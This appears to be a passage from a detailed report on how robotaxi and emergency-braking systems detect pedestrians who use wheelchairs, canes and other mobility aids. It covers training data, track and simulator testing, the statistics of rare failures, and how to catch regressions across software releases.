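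Waymo built both the models and the benchmark, and Li, Huang and colleagues don't say which cases the benchmark contains. They name strollers, animals and traffic cones as examples in a separate test of difficult classes, but don't mention mobility aids in either test. The benchmark also combines rare cases with hard ones, so it's unclear which cases account for the gain. A larger model might be much better at finding distant, half-hidden adults but hardly any better at finding wheelchair users.

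Scaling up also brought diminishing returns. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest this was partly because much driving data is repetitive and partly because errors in the automatic labels limited what the models could learn. In the first stage of training, they used only labels with an auto-labeller confidence of at least 0.3. A wheelchair user whom the auto-labeller missed, or labelled with lower confidence, would not have counted as an example of a person, however many times the fleet recorded her.

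A car also has to run its detector many times a second, which favours small models. Li, Huang and colleagues used their best model to train a small one with 25 million weights, which scored 4.7% higher than the same model trained on human labels alone. That score covers vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. They don't report whether the small model kept the gains on rare objects.

### Training on near misses

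Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving, however many hours a fleet records. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this rarity is a major obstacle to making self-driving cars safe with deep learning. Researchers at the University of Michigan, where Liu works, later trained driving software on simulated near misses as well as crashes. Near misses happen about a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated tests, and they show how a car avoided one. According to University of Michigan Engineering's news release *Self-driving cars*, the method improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test track.

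The training improved the software that controls how the car moves, so the 90% is not a detection rate. The release doesn't report any improvement in detecting pedestrians. Many simulators give this kind of software the correct position of everyone nearby. Software trained that way can learn to brake earlier for a wheelchair user, but not to find her in a camera image.

Near misses on real roads could also provide training examples, but they are hardest to collect when the detector fails, because the car may then log the drive as uneventful.

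### Recording people who use mobility aids

A company can also invite people who use mobility aids to cross a closed road in front of its sensors. It can choose the chairs, the lighting and the distances, and it knows exactly who was there. Zhang and colleagues say that such studies are prohibitively expensive to organise and that researchers rarely share the results because of privacy concerns. A company with thousands of robotaxis can afford them much more easily than a university can. Even at $1,000 a person for pay, transport and staff time, recording 200 people would cost $200,000.

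Variety among participants matters more than the number of crossings. A detector will learn more from 200 people who each cross five times than from ten people who each cross 100 times, although both produce 1,000 recordings. The company should recruit people with different chairs, postures and ways of moving, and disability organisations can help it find them. It should pay participants for travel and waiting time as well as for crossings, and pay for any assistants they bring. If it pays only by the crossing, people who need longer or have to rest will earn less, even though their recordings are among the most useful for training.

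Before they agree to be filmed, participants need to know who will see the recordings, how long the company will keep them, whether it will share them and what happens if they change their minds. The company can delete a recording, but it can't easily remove what a trained network has learned from it. Blurring a face may not make someone anonymous if their wheelchair is custom-built, and a label such as "wheelchair user" may reveal information about their health, which European law protects more strictly than most personal data.

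People filmed on the street by the fleet usually haven't agreed to be recorded or to have the footage used for training. When engineers search the recordings for wheelchairs, they build up a collection of clips showing disabled people in their daily lives, sometimes near their homes or a clinic. The team therefore has good reason to restrict who can see the clips and to delete those it doesn't use.

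Actors are easier to hire, and the Montréal researchers used students. But an able-bodied student in a borrowed wheelchair will probably sit upright and push with both hands. People who use a wheelchair every day may lean to one side, steer with a chin control, carry a ventilator or push with one foot. A sighted actor can hold a white cane, but sweeping it convincingly and waiting at a kerb to listen for traffic take practice. A detector trained on actors may therefore learn postures and movements that differ from those of real wheelchair and cane users.

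Disabled participants can also point out problems that would not appear in any label. In October 2019, a delivery robot waiting to cross a road at the University of Pittsburgh blocked a kerb ramp, and a student in a wheelchair could not get off the road onto the pavement. The operator, Starship Technologies, paused the service within days of its launch, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Better detection alone would not have solved the problem, because the robot was designed to wait there, but a wheelchair user could have warned the designers before the launch.

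The company should also keep some participants' recordings out of the training data, so that engineers can use them to test the retrained detector.

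## Testing before release: what a laboratory or track test can establish

After engineers retrain a detector, they have to decide whether the release that contains it is fit for the road. They can test it on recordings, in a simulator, or in a real car on a closed track, and each method can establish different things. The standard track tests in Europe and the United States don't seem to include anyone with a mobility aid.

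### Recordings, simulators and tracks

A benchmark runs the detector on sensor recordings that annotators have labelled. It is cheap and uses recordings of real people on real streets. If the detector finds 190 of 200 wheelchair users, engineers can claim that it finds roughly 95% of similar wheelchair users in similar conditions. This doesn't show that the car would have stopped, because the recording plays the same way whatever the software decides.

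In a simulator, the software drives a virtual car, and each of its decisions changes what the virtual sensors pick up next, so engineers can test whether the car brakes in time as well as whether it detects the person. But the result applies to real wheelchair users only if the simulated ones look and move like them.

A track test uses the actual car, so it includes the computer's delays and the tyres' grip, which a simulator can only estimate. The test gives solid evidence, but only that this car, running this release, stopped for this dummy at this speed and in this light.

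In all three, the tester knows exactly who was there, puts nobody at risk and can repeat a case almost perfectly. On the track, the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives new cars their star ratings, keeps its pedestrian dummies within 0.2 km/h of the intended speed and, when they cross the road, within five centimetres of the intended path. If a car stops for the dummy in one test and hits it when the test is repeated, the dummy's movement is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

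### The dummies in the standard tests

The best-known track tests rate automatic emergency braking, which stops an ordinary car when its driver fails to react. They don't rate robotaxi software, but they influence what carmakers work on. According to Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), the pedestrian tests use two dummies with moving limbs, an adult and a child, in five situations:

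| Situation | Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the near side | Adult, walking | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Crossing from the far side | Adult, running | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Coming out from behind parked cars | Child, running | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h |
| Walking along the road ahead of the car | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–80 km/h |
| Crossing a road that the car is turning into | Adult, walking | 5 km/h | 10–25 km/h |

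The first four have both day and night versions. Neither dummy has a wheelchair, a walker or a cane. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Low Speed Collisions Protocol* (2026) uses the same two dummies to represent pedestrians.

For an adult crossing from the near side by day, Euro NCAP's protocol lists 30 combinations of car speed and point of impact. The carmaker predicts the result for each one, and Euro NCAP checks five picked at random, so the carmaker can't prepare for only a few known runs. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also awarded points for "robustness", meaning that the car still performs when something about the test changes. One of these changes slows the crossing dummy from 5 to 3 km/h, a plausible speed for someone with a walker.

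Another robustness category, called "appearance", covers pedestrians with a different colour, shape or accessories. A wheelchair or a white cane could arguably count, but Euro NCAP doesn't test this category on the track and relies on evidence that makers submit from their own driving. In its *Field Data Template* (2026), Euro NCAP asks for at least three video clips of three to five seconds in which the system classifies pedestrians correctly. The template also has spaces for detection rates but sets no minimum, and makers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. A maker could submit three clips of people in unusual coats and include no wheelchair or cane users.

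The incentive to do more is small. Pedestrian tests account for 10 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, and the robustness categories for pedestrians are worth one point in total.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) will require automatic braking for pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. Most makers must comply by 1 September 2029, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. The standard's text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, refers to a separate specification for the pedestrian dummy, which covers an adult and a child. In the tests adopted in 2024, dummies cross the road, stand in it and walk along it, with no mobility aids. Even these few scenarios were hard to specify correctly, and NHTSA later had to fix an error in the one with a hidden pedestrian, as the Federal Register's *Federal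 Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) records.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, also rates how well cars brake automatically for pedestrians. Its tests have simulated an adult crossing the road, a child running out from behind parked cars and an adult walking along the road. They don't appear to include a mobility aid either.

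A wheelchair dummy would be harder to build than a standing one. Test dummies are soft, so that a car can hit them at 60 km/h without damage, and they have to resemble a person to cameras, radar and lidar. A steel wheelchair would wreck the front of the car. A foam copy would have to reflect radar as steel does and let some lidar pulses through its wheels. These problems can probably be solved, since the bicycle dummy that Euro NCAP already uses also has spoked wheels and a frame.

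### Reflective clothing that made pedestrians harder to detect

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, IIHS researchers Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested how vehicles respond to a dummy that differs only slightly from the standard one. They drove three small SUVs at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk at night. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips around the limbs and joints, where they help human drivers recognise a moving person. They also varied the street lighting from none to 20 lux, the level US highway officials recommend at crosswalks.

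The Honda CR-V didn't slow down in any run with the jacket or the strips, although it did slow for black or white clothing under street lights. The Mazda CX-5 didn't slow in any run with the strips. Under 20 lux of lighting, it cut its speed by an average of 84% for a dummy in plain black and 62% for one in the reflective jacket. Without street lights, it slowed less for plain black (30%) than for the jacket (53%). The Subaru Forester stopped in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips.

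A test with a plainly dressed dummy would not have revealed this failure, however often IIHS repeated it. Road workers and ambulance crews wear similar strips, though usually on fluorescent material, which Kidd and Spivey didn't test. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cameras may have detected the strips as separate pieces instead of a complete human shape. They warn that detailed specifications for dummies may encourage carmakers to design narrowly for those dummies, and recommend that testing organisations vary the dummies' clothing.

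The study is small, with three cars and at most three runs for each combination of direction, lighting and clothing. But the motoring organisation AAA found the same inconsistency. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that the systems AAA tested in 2025 avoided 60% of night-time impacts, up from none in 2019, and that high-visibility clothing improved avoidance in some cases and caused a complete loss of detection in others. All these systems are simpler than a robotaxi's, and lidar depends much less on how a person is lit. The strips' effect on detection still matters for wheelchair users, because a few centimetres of tape change a person's outline far less than a wheelchair does.

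Euro NCAP had seen similar problems while developing its robustness tests. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues describe trials with four cars in which researchers dressed the dummy in a high-visibility jacket or a dark dress, kept its legs still, or placed traffic cones along the road. Some cars that scored high in the basic test performed much worse after small changes. The dummy with still legs is the closest any of these trials came to a wheelchair user, who also crosses without a walking motion. Palao and colleagues conclude that good results under ideal conditions don't guarantee consistent behaviour in traffic.

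### How many encounters are enough?

A company designing its own test for wheelchair users has to decide how many encounters to include. If it wants to show that the car fails to detect a wheelchair user in time in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, 100 encounters with no misses are far from enough.

If the true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher rate would produce a perfect result even less often. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With no misses in 100 encounters, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one person, the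 limit rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 encounters.

If Euro NCAP's three clips showed randomly chosen encounters, three successes would, by the same calculation, be consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%. The clips are weaker evidence than that, because the maker chooses them.

A test that allows no misses is also hard to pass. A detector that misses 1 person in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would get through 3,000 encounters without a miss only about 22% of the time. Companies that don't want to reject good releases therefore need more encounters and a rule that permits a few misses. They should set that rule before they see the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to find something odd about each miss and exclude it.

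A limit of 1 in 1,000 is also not especially strict. In the earlier example, a fleet of 4,000 cars had 4,000 encounters with wheelchair users a day, so at that rate it would fail to detect about four of them in time every day. Most of those failures would not lead to a collision, because many of the people would be on the pavement or moving away from the car. But to show that the fleet has fewer than one such failure a year, the company would need more than four million encounters without a miss, which is more than any track test could include.

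### Why 3,000 frames can count as 20 cases

Independent encounters with wheelchair users are much harder to collect than images of them. Suppose a company films ten people in wheelchairs and tests its detector on 300 frames of each, and the detector finds them in all 3,000 frames. If every frame were independent, the upper limit for the miss rate would be 0.1%, but frames of the same person are not independent.

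But frames of the same person tend to give the same result. Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-person correlation, which is 0 if the result in one frame doesn't help predict the results in that person's other frames, and 1 if all of them must give the same result. The equivalent number of independent cases is the total number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of frames per person and r is the correlation. With 300 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 299 × 0.5, or 150.5. The 3,000 frames are therefore equivalent to about 20 independent cases, and the upper limit for the miss rate is about 14%, roughly 140 times the limit calculated as if every frame were independent.

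Filming the same ten people for longer hardly helps. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of frames of one person counts as no more than two independent cases, so ten people can't provide more than 20. The company needs more than 1,500 people to reach 3,000 independent cases. The result also depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.1, the same 3,000 frames would count as about 97 cases and the limit would be 3%.

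A test with no misses can't show how correlated misses are, meaning whether they tend to fall on the same people. The company can estimate the correlation by raising the confidence threshold until the detector starts to miss people, then checking whether the misses are concentrated on a few of them. Without a good estimate, it is more cautious to count each person, not each frame, as one observation. Ten people with no misses then give an upper limit of about 26% on the miss rate.

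The same weakness is worse in track tests. If a car stops for one wheelchair dummy 100 times in a row, the engineers have good evidence that it reliably stops for that dummy, but they have tested only one wheelchair.

### People missing from the sample

Even 3,000 independent encounters support a claim only about the kinds of people in the sample. If all 3,000 involve people sitting upright, the test doesn't show how reliably the car detects someone lying back in a reclining wheelchair. The formula is valid only if the tester draws encounters at random from those the car will have on the road, and people who volunteer for a test on a weekday afternoon are not a random sample of wheelchair users.

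Random sampling would not fully solve the problem, because a low miss rate for all wheelchair users can hide a small group that the detector always misses, just as a low rate for all pedestrians can hide a high rate for wheelchair users. Suppose 1 wheelchair user in 5,000 uses a type of chair that the detector never recognises. A random sample of 3,000 wheelchair users has a 55% chance of including none of these people. The test could correctly establish that the miss rate for wheelchair users overall is below 1 in 1,000 while the detector still missed everyone with that type of chair.

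Engineers can deal with this only for groups they have thought of. They can recruit people who use reclining wheelchairs and test them separately, but each new group requires its own 3,000 encounters to meet the same limit. Testing ten kinds of mobility aid by day and by night would take 60,000 encounters. A company will probably accept a looser limit for each group and use what it knows about the detector to decide which groups need the most testing.

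The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, offers a way to organise this work. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a detector that has never learned to recognise a reclining wheelchair can be just as dangerous as a cracked sensor. The standard sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The aim is to make the two hazardous groups, known and unknown, acceptably small.

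Laboratory tests work well for known hazards. Once engineers know that reflective strips can confuse a detector, they can add a dummy with strips to the tests, change the software and confirm that it now works. No list of planned tests would have included the strips before someone had tried them. The hazard to wheelchair users who travel backwards has been known since at least 2017, when Treviranus published her account, so a company that doesn't test for it now can't claim the problem was unforeseeable.

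Engineers can look for unknown hazards by varying conditions at random in a simulator, studying crashes and asking disabled people what goes wrong at crossings. But no laboratory test can measure how many unknown hazards remain, so ISO 21448 also calls for evidence from driving on the road.

### Cruise's internal tests on children

A known hazard can remain even when a company has tested for it. In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. Cruise's cars apparently had trouble recognising children in certain situations, and the company didn't have enough data on how children might behave near the cars. TheStreet's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* quotes an assessment, based on simulations, that Cruise couldn't rule out that a driverless car might have struck a child.

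In one test drive, a car recognised a child-sized dummy and still hit it at 28 miles per hour (45 km/h), according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. That would have counted as a success on a detection benchmark. The failure came later in the software, and only a test of the whole car could reveal it.

Cruise spokesman Erik Moser told TheStreet that the report misrepresented the company's practices and operations. The public evidence consists of press accounts of selected documents, which don't establish how often the cars failed or what Cruise changed afterwards. The simulation result could also reflect the assessor's caution more than any danger from the car, since an honest assessor with too little data would write "can't rule out".

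Still, if the account is broadly right, Cruise's tests worked and the problem was how the company responded to the results. It kept its driverless cars on the road while its own staff were recording these concerns. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which results will block a release, such as any collision with a child or wheelchair dummy at a speed from which the car could have stopped. It should also block a release when there are too few data to decide. Otherwise, software can pass for a group that rarely appears in the recordings simply because there is too little evidence of failure.

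### Generated streets and generated wheelchair users

Artists have long had to build each object in a simulator by hand, so the range of wheelchairs depended on how many models someone had made. Generative simulators produce the sensor data with a neural network trained on video, and an engineer can request a new scene by describing it in words. Waymo (2026) describes one such simulator, the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates matching camera and lidar data and responds as the simulated car steers and brakes. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

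With Waymo's model, which is built on Genie 3, an engineer can take a recorded crossing and change only the time of day, the weather or the behaviour of other road users. If the car stops at noon but not at dusk, the light is the likely cause. Older simulators that reconstruct a recorded street can show visible errors when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, and Waymo reports that its model handles this better. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, the model may also be able to generate types of wheelchair that Waymo's fleet has never recorded.

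The model can also turn ordinary video, such as a dashcam recording, into a simulation that includes lidar. This may be its most useful feature for testing how a car responds to unusual pedestrians. A woman who propels her wheelchair backwards could be filmed once at a real crossing, and engineers could then test the car's response to her actual movement rather than an animator's guess at it.

Waymo's description shows what the model can generate, but gives no measurements of how closely the results match reality and no example with a wheelchair user. In a separate article, *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users*, Waymo says it evaluates its software around pedestrians and cyclists in structured tests and simulation before deployment. It also describes reconstructing 335 dashcam recordings of collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, which other companies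 could also use in simulations. If wheelchair users made up 1% to 2% of the people hit, as they do of pedestrian deaths, the collection would include about three to seven wheelchair users. The article gives no results by mobility aid.

A generated wheelchair user needs checking partly because the lidar data may be wrong. Genie 3 was trained on flat video, and Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data for its own sensors. Its training data presumably included far fewer wheelchairs in lidar than on video. If the model makes a spoked wheel reflect pulses like a solid disc, a person who should return 30 lidar points at 40 metres might return 45, which would make her easier to detect in the simulator than on the road.

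The generated person may also be too typical. If an engineer asks for 1,000 wheelchair users, the model may well produce 1,000 variations on an upright person in a standard chair moving forwards. These would count as far fewer than 1,000 independent cases, for the same reason that 300 frames of one person count as far fewer than 300. The way the person moves may also be wrong. Someone pushing a manual chair speeds up with each push and slows down in between, and has to turn to get round a pothole that a walker would step over. If the model shows the person gliding smoothly across the road, their path will be easier to predict than a real wheelchair user's.

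Engineers can check whether a simulator is realistic by filming real wheelchair users crossing a closed road, recreating the same crossings in the simulator and running the same software release on both. They should compare the number of lidar points, the distance at which the detector first finds each person and when the car starts to brake. If the detector finds real people at 45 metres on average and their simulated versions at 60, the simulator is too easy, and a pass in it can't replace a pass on the track.

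Overall agreement between simulated and real crossings is a poor measure of a simulator's accuracy. Suppose the car brakes too late in 10 of 200 real crossings, and the simulator reproduces only two of those failures but correctly predicts all 190 successes. The simulated and real results agree in 96% of cases, yet the simulator misses eight of the ten failures, which are the cases engineers most need to find. Engineers should report agreement on failures separately, and include enough difficult crossings to produce a useful number of failures for comparison.

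A good match between simulated and real manual wheelchairs doesn't carry over to powered chairs, walkers or canes, so each needs its own check. When the simulator's makers release a new version, engineers have to repeat the comparison before relying on its simulated wheelchair users again.

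## Checking each update for pedestrians it newly misses

Test results apply only to the release that engineers tested. If a detector detects all 3,000 wheelchair users in a test, it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar people, but retraining changes the whole network, so the next release might miss more. The millions of miles a fleet has driven are also mostly evidence about earlier releases.

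Engineers can reuse some evidence from earlier releases. If an update changes only the planning software, the earlier detection results still hold, though the car may respond differently to the same detections. Engineers can also run a new release on the old labelled recordings overnight, but track tests take longer to repeat. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of how companies test automated driving, quotes a testing provider who described integrating the system into a vehicle as a substantial job in itself.

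### Same accuracy, different mistakes

An updated network can improve on average and still fail on cases that the previous one handled. Researchers call such a failure a negative flip, or regression. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) counted negative flips in image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. They compared two networks of the same design that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of the images correctly, but on 10.4% of the images only one of the two was right. Replacing one network with the other would therefore make about 5.2% of the images newly wrong and 5.2% newly right, leaving accuracy unchanged.

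Large improvements also cause negative flips. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one, about 3% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in language models when an update brought a smaller overall gain. If detectors behave the same way, a mature detector that receives frequent small updates needs especially careful checking.

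Knowing in advance which cases an update will break would save a lot of work. Yan and colleagues found that the networks tended to be uncertain about images that flipped, but they were also uncertain about many that didn't. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined other possible warning signs in language models, including how far an update shifts the model's answers. None of them works everywhere, so engineers still have to run both releases and compare the results.

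No one seems to have published a count of negative flips for pedestrian detectors, let alone for wheelchair users. The closest evidence comes from the modified lidar detector that got better at detecting pedestrians and worse at detecting strollers, but its average scores don't show how many individual people it newly missed.

### Where regressions come from

Retraining can make a network lose something it had learned, which researchers call forgetting. Suppose engineers collect 50,000 scenes of snowy streets and continue training the old network on those alone. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors in snow. If the new scenes contain no wheelchair users, the network can get worse at detecting them because no training example corrects it. Mixing in the old scenes helps, but if they contain as many pedestrians as the snowy ones, wheelchair users' share of the pedestrians in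 the training data is halved.

Adding classes can also cause regressions. When Yan and colleagues replaced a network trained on 500 kinds of object with one trained on 1,000, 8.05% of the test images of the original 500 kinds went from correctly to incorrectly classified. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes this kind of error to new classes narrowing the margins between existing ones. A company that adds a wheelchair class to its detector therefore also needs to check that it still detects cyclists and strollers.

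An update can also make the car miss people whose confidence scores were only just above the detection threshold. Suppose the car ignores every detection with a confidence below 0.5. The old network gives most standing adults about 0.9 and a woman in a reclining wheelchair 0.54. The retrained network scores everyone 0.06 lower, so the car still detects the adults at about 0.84 but ignores the woman at 0.48. Raising the threshold to 0.55 to prevent needless braking would also make the car ignore her, even with the old network. Unusual pedestrians are probably more likely to be missed after such changes because their scores tend to be closer to the threshold.

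Some regressions start outside the detector. If engineers change the tracking software to require detections in three consecutive frames instead of two, it may ignore a cane user whom the detector finds in only two frames out of three. Waymo's school-bus fault also started outside the detector, when a change to the prediction software made an existing feature malfunction.

### Training the new network to keep what worked

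Yan and colleagues tried to prevent negative flips during training. Their method, focal distillation, adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers, based on how far the new network's raw outputs are from the old network's on each training image. This difference counts six times as much if the old network classified the image correctly, so training pushes the new network to copy the old one's correct answers more strongly than its mistakes.

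They tested it by training the same small design twice on the same images. The first network had an error rate of 30.24%, except in the last row, where both the old and the new system averaged the outputs of 16 networks:

| How they trained the new network | Error rate | Newly wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Copying the old network equally on all images | 31.12% | 3.90% |
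| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| As a group of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the negative flips, with a small loss of accuracy. The group of 16 networks did better, but a car would need roughly 16 times the computing power to run it. The weighting also needs care. When Yan and colleagues made the old network's successes count 21 times as much instead of six times, negative flips rose to 6.94%, slightly more than with normal training.

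Focal distillation sacrificed more accuracy when the new network was larger and better. It cut the share of newly wrong images from 4.89% to 2.92%, but lost about a sixth of the improvement in accuracy. It hardly helped when the update added 500 classes, leaving about 7% of the images newly wrong.

An engineer could adapt the method by giving extra weight to wheelchair users whom the old detector found. The extra weight would apply only to wheelchair users in the training data, so if there are only 30 of them, the new detector may keep finding those 30 and start missing others who look different.

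### Comparing two releases on the same people

Before each release, engineers run a frozen subgroup test. They fix a set of labelled encounters, the matching rule and the pass mark in advance, then score each kind of road user separately. The following results are invented:

| | Old release misses | New release misses |
|---|---|---|
| 99,800 other pedestrians | 1,000 (1.0%) | 800 (0.8%) |
| 200 wheelchair users | 10 (5%) | 20 (10%) |
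| All 100,000 | 1,010 | 820 |

The overall detection rate rises from 98.99% to 99.18%, but the miss rate for wheelchair users doubles, from 10 in 200 to 20 in 200. The ten extra misses could be chance, so the engineers do a paired comparison, checking how each release did on each wheelchair user. Suppose both releases find the same 176 people and miss the same six. The new release misses 14 people whom the old one found, and finds four whom the old one missed.

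The exact McNemar test uses only the 18 people on whom the releases disagree. If the releases were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible sequences of 18 tosses, and 4,048 of them have four heads or fewer. Doubling that count to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a probability of 8,096/262,144, or about 0.03. By the usual 5% standard, the engineers have evidence of a regression. If they had ignored the pairing and treated the results as two separate groups of 200, a standard test would have given about 0.06, and they might have dismissed the doubling in misses as chance.

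The same harm can easily go undetected in a smaller test. With 50 wheelchair users, the new release might newly miss four and newly find one. The probability is then 12/32, or about 0.38, which is no evidence of a regression. Even if nobody is newly found, at least six people must be newly missed for the result to meet the 5% standard.

A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't show that a release is safe. If the new release misses five of the 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. It would be safer for the company to decide in advance how large an increase it could accept, and to hold the release until the data rule out anything larger. Under that rule, a small sample would delay the release instead of letting it through.

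### Too many comparisons and a worn-out test set

Frequent testing creates the opposite problem, false alarms. A company that issues a release every two weeks and checks 20 groups each time makes 520 comparisons a year. Even if detection never changed, about 26 would look significant at the 5% level, and about half of those would look like improvements. The actual number would be somewhat lower than 26, because an exact test on a handful of people usually has a false-alarm rate below 5%.

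The company could require stronger evidence before it flags a release. Dividing 5% by the year's 520 tests gives a threshold of about 0.0001, which keeps the chance of any false alarm that year below 5%. But even a release that newly found no wheelchair users would then have to newly miss at least 15 to be flagged, and the release that newly missed 14 and newly found four would pass.

It makes more sense to treat a result that reaches the 5% level as a reason to investigate. Twenty comparisons produce about one false alarm per release, which is manageable. Someone watches the 18 clips, looks for a common cause and runs both releases on wheelchair users who weren't in the first test. A false alarm has a 5% chance of recurring in this second test, so the number of false alarms would fall from 26 a year to one or two.

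Results from a test set become too optimistic as engineers reuse it. Suppose they train 20 candidate networks, each of which would miss 10% of wheelchair users on the road, and test them all on the same 200 wheelchair users. The average candidate will miss 20, but if their results vary independently, the best score will be only about 12 misses, by chance. The engineers choose that candidate and report a miss rate of 6%, but it will still miss 10% on the road. In practice, the candidates' mistakes overlap, so the effect is smaller.

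Engineers also study the failures in the test set and fix them. After a year of this, the detector may have improved only at finding those 200 people. A company can guard against this by keeping a second test set that the developers never see and using it only for the final decision.

Engineers can update the frozen set with recordings of new people and new wheelchair designs before each comparison, as long as they test both releases on the same encounters. This is possible because they can rerun the old release on any recording.

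### Replaying past failures

For the next check, engineers can save the recording whenever the fleet misses a pedestrian or brakes too late, and run every later release on it. *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022) describes a similar practice at Waymo, which can add rare scenarios to its closed-course tests as it discovers them.

Developers have probably trained the detector on its old failures, so a perfect score on them doesn't measure how often it detects pedestrians in new situations. Even one failure, though, means that a known problem has come back. Engineers should also vary each case in simulation, for example by starting the wheelchair user two metres further along the kerb, to check that the software hasn't just learned the original recording.

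Waymo's *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) also describes a formal test of this kind. Before starting driverless service under new conditions, engineers run a candidate release through a set of simulated scenarios. They score each scenario for collisions and serious injuries, then compare the combined results with acceptance criteria. A release that performs worse than its predecessor around wheelchair users could still meet those criteria unless the scenarios involving them have a separate limit.

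### Running the new release without letting it drive

Shadow mode is the first check that uses situations nobody picked in advance. The old release drives while the new one processes the same sensor data in the background, and the car records where they disagree. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla with being the first company to explicitly propose selecting data this way on mass-produced cars. If a car's computer can't run both releases at once, the company can run the new one later on uploaded recordings.

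Shadow mode covers many more pedestrians than a laboratory test. In the earlier example, each car met 500 pedestrians a day, one of whom used a wheelchair. If a company runs shadow mode on 400 cars, they meet 200,000 pedestrians a day, including 400 wheelchair users. At the rates in the invented test, the new release would miss about 28 wheelchair users a day that the old one detected, and detect about eight that the old one missed. If the releases were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 days.

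Annotators still have to work out which release was right. If the releases disagree about 1% of pedestrians, annotators have 2,000 clips a day to check, which takes about five and a half hours at ten seconds a clip. They never see the people both releases miss, who at those rates would include another 12 wheelchair users a day. Shadow mode is therefore good at finding regressions but poor at measuring how many people the new release misses in total.

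Testing a new release on recordings of drives controlled by the old one can make the new release look safer than it is. Suppose the old software detected a woman in a wheelchair at 40 metres and slowed the car. On the same recording, the new software detects her only at 25 metres, but the car is already moving slowly, so there appears to be plenty of time to stop. If the new software had been driving, the car might have reached that point too fast to stop gently. Engineers should therefore compare the distance at which each release first detects a person, and simulate what would have happened with the new release in control.

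### Letting it drive a few cars first

In a staged rollout, the company gives the new release control of a small part of the fleet and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a serious fault, but a small first stage will probably not reveal a rare one. If a release newly fails in 1 in 1,000 encounters with wheelchair users, 40 cars will have about 280 such encounters in a week, with a 76% chance of no failures. With 400 cars, that chance falls to about 6%. Across the full fleet of 4,000, the failure would occur about four times a day.

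Waymo's school-bus regression seems to have got through this way. According to the company's report to NHTSA, the first known failure came on 22 September 2025, after most of the fleet had presumably received the faulty release. Waymo chose to issue a hotfix on 30 October and finished installing it eight weeks after the first failure.

Rolling the cars back to the previous release can be faster than writing a fix. The company needs to keep that release ready to install and know that it still works with the current maps and other software. Rollback also brings back the old release's faults. In the invented example, it would halve the misses of wheelchair users but increase those of other pedestrians by a quarter. Rollback is most attractive in the first days of a rollout, when few cars have the update and the previous release is still well understood.

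A fix is a new release and needs the same checks. The NTSB is investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin in January 2026, after the hotfix had reached the whole fleet. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Machine Record, an online registry of such cases. Most of the reported incidents happened after the fix, but that isn't conclusive because the fix had been in place for almost a year, while the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months.

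### What the rules on updates require

In many countries, an authority has to approve a vehicle model before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 156 (UNECE, *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas*, 2021) extends this approval process to software updates. Makers must have a certified system for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the maker must assess whether it affects an approved system, changes the vehicle's functions or makes earlier test results out of date. The maker must also record the update's purpose and confirm that it has passed "verification and validation", but the regulation lets the maker choose the tests.

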